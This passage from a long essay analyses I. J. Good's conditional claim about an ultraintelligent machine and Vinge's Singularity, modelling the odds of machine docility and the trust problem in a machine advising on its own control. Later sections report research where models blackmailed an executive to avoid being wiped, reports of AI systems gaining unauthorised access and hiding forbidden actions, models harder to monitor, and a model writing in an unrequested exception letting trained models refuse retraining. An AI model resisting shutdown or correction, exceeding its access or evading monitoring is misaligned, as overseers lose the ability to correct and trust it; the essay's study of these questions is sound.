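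One keynes, a joke unit, was about three times Britain's annual national income in the early 1960s. A megakeynes, or a million keynes, was more than the whole world would have produced in a hundred thousand years at the rate of that time. No improvement in economic policy or industrial research could be worth so much, so the figure makes sense only as the value of human survival over a very long future.

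Surviving "indefinitely" is a demanding standard. If the risk of extinction is a steady 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand is about one in twenty thousand. Any constant risk, however small, makes extinction almost certain eventually. To have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, people must keep pushing the annual risk down towards zero. This supports a charitable reading of Good's first sentence. Long-run survival does depend on something that lowers the risk permanently, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would do this, though he gave no argument that nothing else could.

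Good immediately qualified this valuation, writing that the machine was worth far more than Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", so it might be worth minus a megakeynes. He raised "the opposite possibility" that the human race would become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

The uncertain sign of the machine's value matters more than Good let it appear. On his own figures, the decision to build it depends almost entirely on the probability that the sign is positive, and hardly at all on the price. Good estimated that at £10 for each artificial neuron, a copy of a whole brain would cost about £100,000 million, or one keynes, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of that. But if the good outcome is worth a megakeynes (a million keynes) and the bad outcome costs a megakeynes, a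 machine costing one keynes is worth building as soon as the probability of the good outcome exceeds 0.5000005. If the probability is below one half, building the machine brings an expected loss even if it is free.

### A choice between two risks

Good compared the machine with its price, but for someone deciding whether to build it the more useful comparison is with the danger of doing without it. Four probabilities are enough to set this out. Let *a* be the chance that humanity survives to some chosen date without the machine. Let *s* be its chance of surviving with a docile machine, *e* its chance with a machine that is not docile, and *p* the chance that the machine turns out docile. If survival is all that counts, building is worth it when

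ps + (1 − p)e > a

As long as a docile machine is safer than an undocile one, this is the same as

p > (a − e)/(s − e)

Good wrote about all four quantities without giving a value to any. He says in his opening sentence that *a* is low. He describes *s* as "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", conceding that it is less than 1. The uncertain sign relates to *e*, and his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it relates to *p*.

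To see how the quantities work together, take *s* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.1. These values are only illustrations.

| Chance of survival without the machine (*a*) | Chance of docility needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | none |
| 0.3 | more than 0.24 |
| 0.6 | more than 0.59 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.82 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.94 |
| 0.95 or above | no value is enough |

The safer the world is without the machine, the surer its builders need to be that it will be docile. If people have a 60% chance of surviving without it, somewhat better than even odds of docility justify building it. If they have a 90% chance, the builders need to be about 94% sure. Two people who agree about everything to do with the machine can therefore disagree about whether to build it, because one of them thinks humanity is less likely to survive without it.

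The first row explains why Good, oddly, put his proviso about docility in a subordinate clause and moved on. Taken literally, his opening sentence puts *a* close to zero. Building is then the right choice however poor the odds of docility are, since even a machine that nobody controls leaves some chance of survival. If *a* is 0.6 or 0.9, the proviso becomes the most important part of his paragraph.

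The other two values matter in different circumstances. In a dangerous world, how bad an undocile machine would be matters a lot. With *a* at 0.6, raising *e* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the required *p* from 0.59 to 0.22. In a safe world, the same change lowers it only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the quality of the docile machine matters more. If a docile machine gives people only an 80% chance of survival, perhaps because its owners use it to fight each other, nobody who already has a 90% chance should build one.

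The inequality covers only survival, so it leaves out some things that Good cared about. A redundant but comfortable human race counts as having survived, and utopia gets no more weight than bare existence. People who value the good outcome very highly will accept a lower *p* than the table gives.

### Why early?

Good also wrote that the machine must be built "early", which makes sense only if the danger continues from year to year. A 1% annual risk of extinction gives a chance of surviving fifty years, *a*, of about 0.6, while a 0.2% annual risk gives about 0.9. If so, each year of delay raises the chance that a catastrophe happens before the machine can help prevent it.

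But waiting may also help, if people use the time to make the machine more likely to be docile. Suppose that the annual risk is 1% and that a machine built today would be docile with probability 0.7. If *s* and *e* are counted from the day the machine starts work, building now gives a 69.5% chance of survival. Waiting ten years means first surviving the decade, which has a 90% chance. The delay improves the overall chance of survival if it raises the probability of docility from 0.7 to at least 0.79. If the annual risk is smaller, a smaller improvement is enough.

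Whether "early" is good advice therefore depends on how fast people are learning to make such machines safe, compared with how fast the risk of disaster from other causes builds up while they wait. Good did not discuss this tradeoff in the paper, though he had come close in the 1959 report, when he wanted to lengthen the transition. An early start is compatible with a slow transition, but he left out the slow transition when he wrote the sentence about survival.

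### Whether the premise holds

The twentieth century provides a rough test of Good's view that human survival depended on the machine. He thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. None did, and people survived. In the summer of 1963, between his first draft and his final version, the American and Soviet governments reduced the danger without a machine's advice by agreeing on a direct communications link and, with Britain, on a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

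Humanity's survival is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, and it is fair to weigh that evidence with the Bayesian methods Good used as a statistician. If one hypothesis gave humanity a 5% chance of reaching 2000 without the machine and another gave it 60%, survival is twelve times as probable under the second. Anyone who began undecided between them should now favour the second by twelve to one. This figure needs some caution, because nobody would be here to calculate it if humanity had died out, and philosophers disagree about how much to discount for that. Survival also cannot be used to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance, which is the difference that matters most in the table. It also provides little evidence about the next century, when the dangers may be new.

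*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) raises a different doubt about a modern argument similar to Good's, that people should accept a worse climate in the short term to develop a superintelligence that will then repair it. The paper concludes that nobody has enough reason to think such a system is both close enough and capable enough of solving major human problems to justify taking substantial risks to build it. The judgement about how close it is can quickly go out of date, but the point about the risks of trying to build it applies to Good's argument regardless of the date.

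The inequality applies only if whoever tries to build the machine is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt lowers people's chance of survival from 60% to 55%. If *q* is one half, the required chance of docility rises from 0.59 to about 0.65. If *q* is one tenth, even certain docility is not enough, because nine attempts in ten would fail and leave people worse off. The argument that people need the machine to survive is thus very sensitive to the harm done in trying to build it.

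The harder condition is that the machine be *capable of resolving major human problems*. A cleverer mind might simply solve disease, but preventing nuclear war also requires agreement. In 1963 plenty of people could already describe a safer arrangement between the powers. The difficulty was getting governments that distrusted each other to accept one. A machine could devise better terms, or better ways of checking that each side kept to them. If it only makes "useful political and economic suggestions", as Good put it in 1962, somebody still has to accept them. The value of *e* becomes very important if the machine can impose its terms instead.

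*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks the more basic question of whether general intelligence helps a species survive. The paper separates survival value, meaning a contribution to how long a species lasts, from usefulness for other ends and from moral worth. It argues that the evidence does not justify the usual confidence in the supreme value of general intelligence. Good's phrase about problems made by "microbes and men" gives this some support, because although microbes threatened people long before people were clever, building a hydrogen bomb took a great deal of intelligence.

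The objection weakens the idea that more intelligence means more safety. It is less effective against the claim that a docile machine would help, because people can direct such a machine at a chosen danger, whereas evolution never directed human intelligence at anything. It still suggests that *s* may be lower than Good's "good chance" if a docile machine would design weapons as readily as vaccines.

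Good reasonably thought that a desperate enough situation would justify building a very risky machine, but he did not show that humanity's situation was desperate or that only this machine could relieve it.

### Vinge's argument without the rescue

Nuclear war also appears in Vinge's first account of the Singularity, but for a different reason. In his 1983 column in *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in part, a nuclear war keeps the world of a far-future story intelligible. Without it, superhuman intelligence would arrive before the story takes place and make its world impossible to understand.

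Good thought the machine would save people from catastrophe. In Vinge's column, a war is a way to keep the machine out of a story, because it would set technology back and delay the Singularity. Vinge was writing about plots, not recommending a war. But his remark implies that without a war the Singularity will happen, whether or not people need the machine or even want it.

Vinge's 1993 essay does not mention nuclear war, although he took up the subject again in later years. He returned in the essay to the troubles of science-fiction writers, whom he described as facing "an opaque wall across the future", but he no longer offered them a nuclear war as a way round it. Because he left out Good's opening sentence, a reader who knew Good only through Vinge would not learn that Good had thought the machine necessary for human survival.

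Vinge did not need the sentence, because he thought that the Singularity would come if it was possible at all. The term *a* then drops out of the inequality, because nobody is choosing between a world with the machine and a world without it. The remaining question is how good *p*, *s* and *e* can be made. Good hoped that people would survive by means of the machine, whereas Vinge's subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, is about surviving its arrival.

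Vinge did describe a world without the machine, in case he was wrong. If hardware stopped improving and the runaway never began, he expected a glut of technical riches and an end to progress. That future is hardly deadly, so it implies a high value of *a*. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind under control, which implies a low value of *p*. With those two values, Good's reasoning would lead to leaving the machine unbuilt.

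## Whether the machine would stay under human control

Good's case for building the machine depends heavily on *p*, the chance that it turns out docile, but his 1965 paper contains almost nothing about how to raise that chance. The only hint is his proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The proviso assumes that people will not know how to control the machine when they switch it on, since otherwise they would have no reason to ask. Barrat reads it the same way, saying that Good did not expect people to find a method, so "the machine will have to tell us itself". The proviso also assumes that a method exists, that people can carry it out, and that it will still work after the machine has improved itself. Good made the machine's willingness to answer a condition, but he did not consider that even a perfectly docile machine might answer that nobody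 can control a machine like it for long.

### Trusting the answer

Suppose the machine tells its builders how to control it. A docile machine would give the best instructions it could, but a machine that wanted to escape control could give instructions that looked just as good and contained a flaw too subtle for the builders to find. The builders can therefore rely on the instructions only if they already have good reason to think the machine docile, which is what they hoped to achieve by asking. People have to make the machine docile before they can rely on its advice. Good's 1959 proposal followed this order, since he wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings and did not suggest that the machines would explain how.

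Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of the machine's answer. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is docile before it answers, and suppose that a docile machine's instructions always pass the builders' checks. Let *f* be the probability that an undocile machine's instructions pass as well. Once a set of instructions has passed, the probability that the machine is docile is

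p/(p + (1 − p)f)

If *p* is 0.5 and the builders cannot tell good instructions from bad, *f* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. If their checks catch nine in ten bad sets of instructions, *f* is 0.1 and the checks raise the probability to about 0.91.

People can often check an answer they could not have found, such as the combination to a safe. A method of controlling the machine is harder to check, because the builders need to know that the method will never fail, even in situations they cannot test. They might want to confine the machine while they study its advice, but Vinge thought this impractical.

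The word "enough" in Good's proviso suggests a partial solution. Answering one question honestly takes less docility than serving people forever, so a slightly docile machine might help its builders make a more docile one. This works best if the early machines are simple enough for people to check. It is less likely to work if Good was right that a mechanical brain is not much use below a critical size, because there would then be little time between machines too weak to advise anyone and machines too clever to check.

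A docile first machine would also not guarantee docile successors. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, so each machine would have to pass its docility on. If each generation improved on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. If each machine had a 99% chance of passing docility on, independently of the others, the chance of it lasting through all 49 generations would be about 61%. If each had a 95% chance, the overall chance would be about 8%. For a 90% chance overall, each machine would need about a 99.8% chance of passing docility on.

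These figures may be too pessimistic, because the handovers would not be independent. A docile machine cleverer than its builders should be better than they were at making its successor docile, and it could refuse to build a successor until it was sure. The first handover, from people to machine, would then be the most dangerous.

### The missing condition

Many people have only seen Good's paragraph without the proviso. Barrat lists it among the ideas that writers on the subject nearly always leave out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, has a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", where Good had a comma. Chalmers's quotation has the same full stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the condition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an extract on the reading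 site Bookmate shows.

Good was inconsistent about this. In his conclusions he repeated, without any condition, that the machine would be the last invention people would need to make.

Good's full sentence is conditional, so a person can accept it and still expect a catastrophe. Without the condition, it becomes a promise that people will never need to invent anything again. The shortened sentence can also mean that people will need no more inventions because they will be extinct, and Barrat's title, *Our Final Invention*, plays on both meanings.

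Vinge quoted the proviso in full, so he was not attacking a weakened version of Good.

### Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees

Vinge replied in one sentence that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The word "tool" does not appear in the lines Vinge had just quoted from Good, though it fairly describes an invention that people keep under control.

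The comparison is hard to dispute as a remark about power, since people keep chimpanzees in cages even though chimpanzees are much stronger.

Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This comparison is a weak guide to what goals the machine would have. Rabbits did not design human beings, choose their aims, or test early versions and discard the ones that harmed rabbits. People will be able to do the equivalent with their machines, at least at the start, and can also put their wishes into words.

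Human aims come from natural selection, which favoured ancestors who competed well for food and mates. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* argues that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with, but can design the motives of machines. Vinge partly conceded this later in his essay, when he compared machines with people made more intelligent by technology. He allowed that a creature built from scratch might be "a much more benign entity" than one "based on fang and talon".

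Greater intelligence does not determine a mind's aims either. Good defined his machine by its intellectual ability, which can serve almost any purpose. A chemist can use the same knowledge to make medicines or poisons. The definition does not imply that an ultraintelligent machine would want its freedom or that it would care about anybody.

Vinge's point is more convincing with natural selection in place of the rabbits, because natural selection did produce human beings. It favoured whatever left more surviving descendants, and it shaped human brains and appetites accordingly. People then invented contraception, and many who still have those appetites do not want children. So a process can thoroughly shape a mind without giving it the aim that the process rewarded. Engineers have some advantages over natural selection, since they can plan ahead, inspect what they have made and correct it,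 but building the machine does not guarantee that it will share their aims.

If Vinge's sentence is right, people could not control the machine, but it could still be good to them. Parents get up at three in the morning for a baby that has no power over them, and they overrule it whenever they think they know better. A machine could look after people in the same way.

### Bostrom and the serious mistake

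Bostrom took a much more hopeful view in a 1998 comment on Vinge's claim that people cannot know what will follow the Singularity. He reasoned that because people will create the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values. It might acquire values nobody intended, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. Otherwise it would have its creators' values and would not change the most fundamental ones.

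Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and take up a worthier goal. He argued that this is at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. It could devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build a superintelligence with that goal.

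Bostrom was right that intelligence alone does not make a mind rebel. His conclusion about values is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine with unintended values is by definition the result of a mistake. His argument does not establish how likely that mistake is, and there are many opportunities to make it.

The creators first have to specify what they want. Good's 1959 phrase, "the aim of serving human beings", leaves open whose wishes count when people disagree, whether the machine should do what people ask or what is good for them, and how much weight to give to people not yet born. A machine that took the phrase to mean protecting everybody's health might never let anyone ride a motorcycle.

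The creators then have to get the aim into the machine. In an ordinary program, an engineer can write an aim as a line of code, but Good expected his machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and a network acquires its behaviour through training. Trainers reward what the network does, and quite different aims can lead to the same behaviour. A network that aims to help people and one that aims only to look helpful will behave alike while somebody is watching. This answers Bostrom's puzzle about the park benches. Nobody would choose park benches as an aim, but people might choose a sensible aim and train a network that learned a different one.

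If a machine's fundamental values never change, as Bostrom thought, any mistaken ones will persist, and the machine will have a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct them. Researchers call the opposite disposition, a willingness to be corrected or shut down, *corrigibility*. It is the closest modern term to Good's docility. Even a machine with exactly its creators' values could lack it, because people who are sure they are right seldom accept correction. Builders may also be reluctant to require it if, as Vinge argued, competition favours less restricted machines.

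### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge kept one of Good's ideas about how a superior mind might behave, the "Meta-Golden Rule," which does not involve control. Under this rule, people should treat their inferiors, including animals and any machine less intelligent than they are, as they would like their superiors to treat them. An ultraintelligent machine that followed the rule would apply it to people.

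Vinge called this "a wonderful, paradoxical idea" and saw in it a first glimpse of the ethics that might apply in the Post-Human era. He said most of his friends did not believe in it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

The ordinary Golden Rule benefits neighbours because they can return both kindnesses and injuries, but an inferior can return neither. Suppose a mind loses an amount *c* by being kind to its inferiors, and would gain *b* if its own superior were kind to it. If the superior will behave the same way whatever the mind does, the mind simply loses *c* by being kind to its inferiors.

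An intelligence explosion might provide the missing benefit, because every machine in the series has a less intelligent predecessor and can expect a more intelligent successor. If each machine is kind to its predecessor only when that predecessor was kind to the one before it, and the chance that a successor will arrive is *π*, then a machine gains from being kind whenever *πb* is greater than *c*. When *b* is ten times *c*, any chance above one in ten is enough.

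This arrangement collapses if everyone knows which machine will be the last, because that machine has no superior to fear and so no reason to be kind. The machine before it will then expect bad treatment whatever it does, so it has no reason to be kind either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier machine and to the people at the start. Uncertainty about which machine is the last prevents this. But a series in which every mind is unkind is just as stable, because a single kind machine would give something up and get nothing in return.

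Vinge hinted at another reading when he wrote that if people were able to follow the rule, it "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". On this reading, kindness is evidence about how intelligent minds behave, whether or not anyone rewards it. A species that is good to creatures unable to repay it shows that such minds exist. But one species is weak evidence about minds that people build by quite different means, and the way people treat rabbits and chimpanzees is not encouraging.

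Vinge could not find where Good had stated the Meta-Golden Rule, and people on the net pointed him only to related work, such as G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley's writing on "metalaw", rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. The wording of the rule is therefore Vinge's paraphrase from memory, and it does not show whether Good had machines in mind. The rule would still help answer Good's question about dismantling an obsolete machine.

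### Docility in present models

Nobody can test the proviso directly, because no machine yet far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. But AI developers can test whether the values they train into present models still guide their behaviour in situations the training did not cover. *Alignment* is the developers' term for the attempt to give AI systems the aims and behaviour that people intend.

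In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. In one run the model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, that it could not do so after being wiped, and that it should therefore use the affair to stop him. Good had thought the important thing was the aim of serving people, but in this run the model treated that aim as a reason to resist them.

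Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude misbehaved in tests because almost all of its training in good behaviour at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests asked it to act on its own with software tools. They tried several ways to correct Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. The table gives the size of each set of training examples in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

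| Content of the training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists and explains its ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| It advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone achieved little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons helped far more. The examples in the last row never put the model itself in a dilemma, yet they worked as well as a set 28 times the size and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training directly on imitations of the tests is risky because it can improve the test score without much changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

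The team also trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Although the stories did not focus on blackmail, training on a large collection of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later training.

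These results are good evidence that values can carry over to situations quite unlike the training. They also show that Anthropic made the kind of serious mistake Bostrom described, then found and largely repaired it. The repair was possible because the model could not stop anyone from retraining it.

The repair was uneven, though. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what the model itself believes. If good behaviour is partly tied to a character called Claude, it may weaken when the model plays a different character.

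Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that examples of good behaviour do not fully determine a model's values. They trained models on documents about their intended character, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The experiment gives researchers a way to measure the problem of different aims behind the same behaviour. The method also gives developers some influence over which aims a model learns, and the team used it to substantially reduce misbehaviour like blackmail.

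Such successes do not always transfer from one model to another. OpenAI found in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios brought broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

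Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These claims are compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who were looking for the methods that carried over best and rejected several that carried over less well. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to others.

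Present models are easy to control most of the time, and developers can often repair the failures they find. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

That worry is reasonable, because the tests provide little evidence about an ultraintelligent machine. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests of blackmail and similar behaviour. If a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations like those in the trials. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". Developers have to collect most of their evidence in other situations,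 because a realistic test of whether a machine would seize power gives it a chance to do so.

Kutasov and colleagues judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. The machine Good described would be capable enough, and it might also recognise a test and behave well only because it was being tested.

### Machines that help to align machines

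Some researchers now hope to do roughly what Good proposed, but with machines that people can still check. Carlsmith wants to use AI systems to help make the next generation of them safe. A common objection is that training may produce motives utterly unlike human ones. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) replies that an AI with such motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a machine could be docile enough to help without caring about people.

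There is already some evidence that such help is useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures of AI models, including deception and flattery. For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and trained another model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, then used the scores on safety tests to improve its method. The best methods reduced all ten failures significantly and also worked on tests that Claude had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving Claude the human researchers' ideas at the start did not improve its results.

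Chen and colleagues chose problems for which public tests already existed. The tests showed whether a method worked, so Claude's sincerity hardly mattered. In the formula above, this corresponds to a low *f*. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous where people have to judge the work themselves, because its errors may pass unnoticed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes the same limit: researchers can measure common failures of alignment, but measuring success is "enormously challenging".

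Checking may also become harder as models improve. People can currently catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Unless these methods improve quickly enough, *f* will rise just as the advice becomes more valuable.

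*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives a small-scale example of the problem from December 2026. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help make a model more corrigible, even in extreme cases. Claude wrote the instructions for producing the training documents and added an exception that Lundqvist had not requested: a model could refuse to make a change itself if it found the change abhorrent. The trained model never agreed to objectionable retraining, however many documents Lundqvist used, although the same technique worked for other unlikely beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed for an explanation, Claude said it had added the exception itself, probably copying a common formula.

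Carelessness explains this about as well as reluctance does, and one user's experience proves little. But Lundqvist had a way to test the training, and its failure led to the discovery of the exception. People who asked an ultraintelligent machine how to keep it under control could fully test its answer only on the machine itself, and they might discover a flaw only after losing control.

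## Routes and dates: from brain theory to hardware trends

Good and Vinge had different ideas of what it would take to build a superhuman mind. Good thought that designers needed to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both", so he spent most of his 1965 paper on a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning. Vinge had no such theory, and expected superhuman intelligence mainly because computer hardware kept improving.

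### Good's theory of the brain

Good started from Hebb's *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that fire as a unit for up to half a second. An assembly corresponds roughly to one item of conscious thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase. While it is active, it inhibits the rest of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, enough to keep any other assembly from becoming very active.

Good added *subassemblies*, smaller and more densely interconnected groups of neurons. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. The person is not conscious of them, but they help determine which assembly fires next.

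He illustrated this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If Aitken's brain had one assembly for each of the ten digits, the digit he had just spoken could not determine the next one, because every digit appears many times with different successors. But the last six digits could, as long as no run of six occurs twice. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. In Good's theory, the subassemblies left over from the last six digits jointly activate the right assembly. Good also saw that the slowest pace at which Aitken could recite would indicate how long these subassemblies last, since they would fade if he went too slowly.

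Good treated recall as a search for a document in a library, with clues in place of index terms. If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

Here D is the memory, the Ws are the clues, and I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which a clue raises the memory's probability. If a memory starts with a probability of one in 10,000, three clues that each make it ten times as probable raise it to one in ten. The formula only adds terms, so a brain could carry it out by adding the strengths of connections. Good suggested that the subassemblies two ideas share embody the term that links them. Because real clues overlap, the formula needs corrections for pairs of clues, triples and so on. Good thought the brain's "magical proficiency" in recall came largely from handling these corrections.

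People also make connections they have never encountered before. Someone who has never thought about ferry fares still connects "ferry" with "fare", because they group ferries with buses. Good supposed that when several related assemblies are slightly active together, a new assembly may form that represents the whole group, perhaps named "vehicle". He thought this would feel like a flash of inspiration.

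Storing meanings also saves a lot of space. If people can express each idea in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links for each pair of associated ideas, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good concluded that, for the same reason, an ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings.

### The machine Good expected

The theory led Good to expect a machine unlike the computers of his day. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs to associate, and a computer that works through lists one after another would be very slow. He estimated that the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and guessed that even a millionfold advantage in speed would not make up for so much simultaneous activity. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be "ultraparallel", an artificial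 neural network with millions of parts working at once. He proposed connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, and strengthening a connection by tuning it more exactly.

People would teach this machine much as they teach a child, through reward and punishment, and a robot body would make the lessons easier. The machine would need to be very good at ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it.

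Good's forecast was accurate in outline. Today's leading AI models are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections and handle language fluently. But engineers built them without Good's theory or any agreed theory of how brains store meaning. Good had allowed for this, since he thought a network might learn semantics for itself if its designers chose the right settings.

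Some of Good's details were wrong. He thought connection strengths should take only a few fixed values and change occasionally, at random, because otherwise they would vary too quickly to be useful. Engineers avoid this problem by calculating very small changes to the strengths. Good also expected most of the difficulty to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, but engineers built machines that could write essays long before they had a robot that could climb a tree like an ape.

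One remark in the paper makes the brain theory seem less necessary. Good supposed that "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design", so a carelessly designed machine with ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one with a billion. If the number of components a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows by that factor of ten thousand in about 27 years. Anyone who accepts this can wait for the hardware and worry less about understanding the brain, which is close to what Vinge did.

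### Vinge's hardware curve

Vinge wrote in 1993 that hardware progress had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he based his forecast largely on that trend. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers were as powerful as a human brain. He expected such machines only when hardware was substantially more powerful than that, because developing the software would involve many false starts.

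Nobody knew how much computing power a brain had. Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by the Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. The table shows when hardware would catch up in each case, for different doubling times.

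| Shortfall in 1992 | Doublings needed | One doubling a year | One every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 2002 | 2012 |
| Ten-billionfold | 33 | 2025 | 2058 |

Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, or 2002 to 2032. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 falls within it.

In comments he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge said that his original text had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that engineers might have all the computing power they needed and still be unable to organise the parts to behave in a superhuman way. He recommended watching progress with large software projects and in applying biological models to massively parallel systems. Those models, he suggested, might make the "teaching" of machines possible. Good had started with this approach forty years earlier. Vinge went further in *Talk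 for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he listed neural nets among the old biological ideas for which the hardware "may be up to the promise", and described programming as an exercise in training.

### Four routes

Good wrote about one kind of machine. Vinge gave four ways in which technology might produce a superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
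2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge's list of routes changed over the years. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he treated biology as one form of intelligence amplification and added another route, a world full of tiny networked computers. By 2010 he was calling this route "Digital Gaia".

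In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge called the variety of routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity was likely. Having several routes does raise the odds if they are independent. If four such routes each have a 30% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%.

But Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly, so all four could fail together. If hardware has a 50% chance of improving enough, and each route then has an independent 60% chance of success, each has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 49%, compared with 76% if the routes were fully independent, and adding more routes can't raise it above 50%. Having several routes helps if one of them meets its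 own difficulty, such as AI software that never works, but not if hardware stops improving altogether.

Having several routes also makes the event harder to prevent. Preventing Good's machine would mean stopping one recognisable kind of project, but closing all of Vinge's routes would also mean stopping work on faster networks, artificial limbs that connect to nerves, and treatments for failing memory, most of which has nothing to do with superhuman minds. Vinge estimated in 2010 that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working along these routes, many without knowing it.

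The third and fourth routes also change what people have to decide. Good's proviso about docility makes sense for a machine separate from its owners, who can ask it how to keep it under control. It is much harder to apply to a woman who does half her thinking with an implanted computer, because she is both the owner and the thing that needs controlling. Vinge later described the Singularity as the point at which people "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans. The words "or become" mean that people have to ask what they might turn into as well as what a machine might do to them.

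### Intelligence amplification

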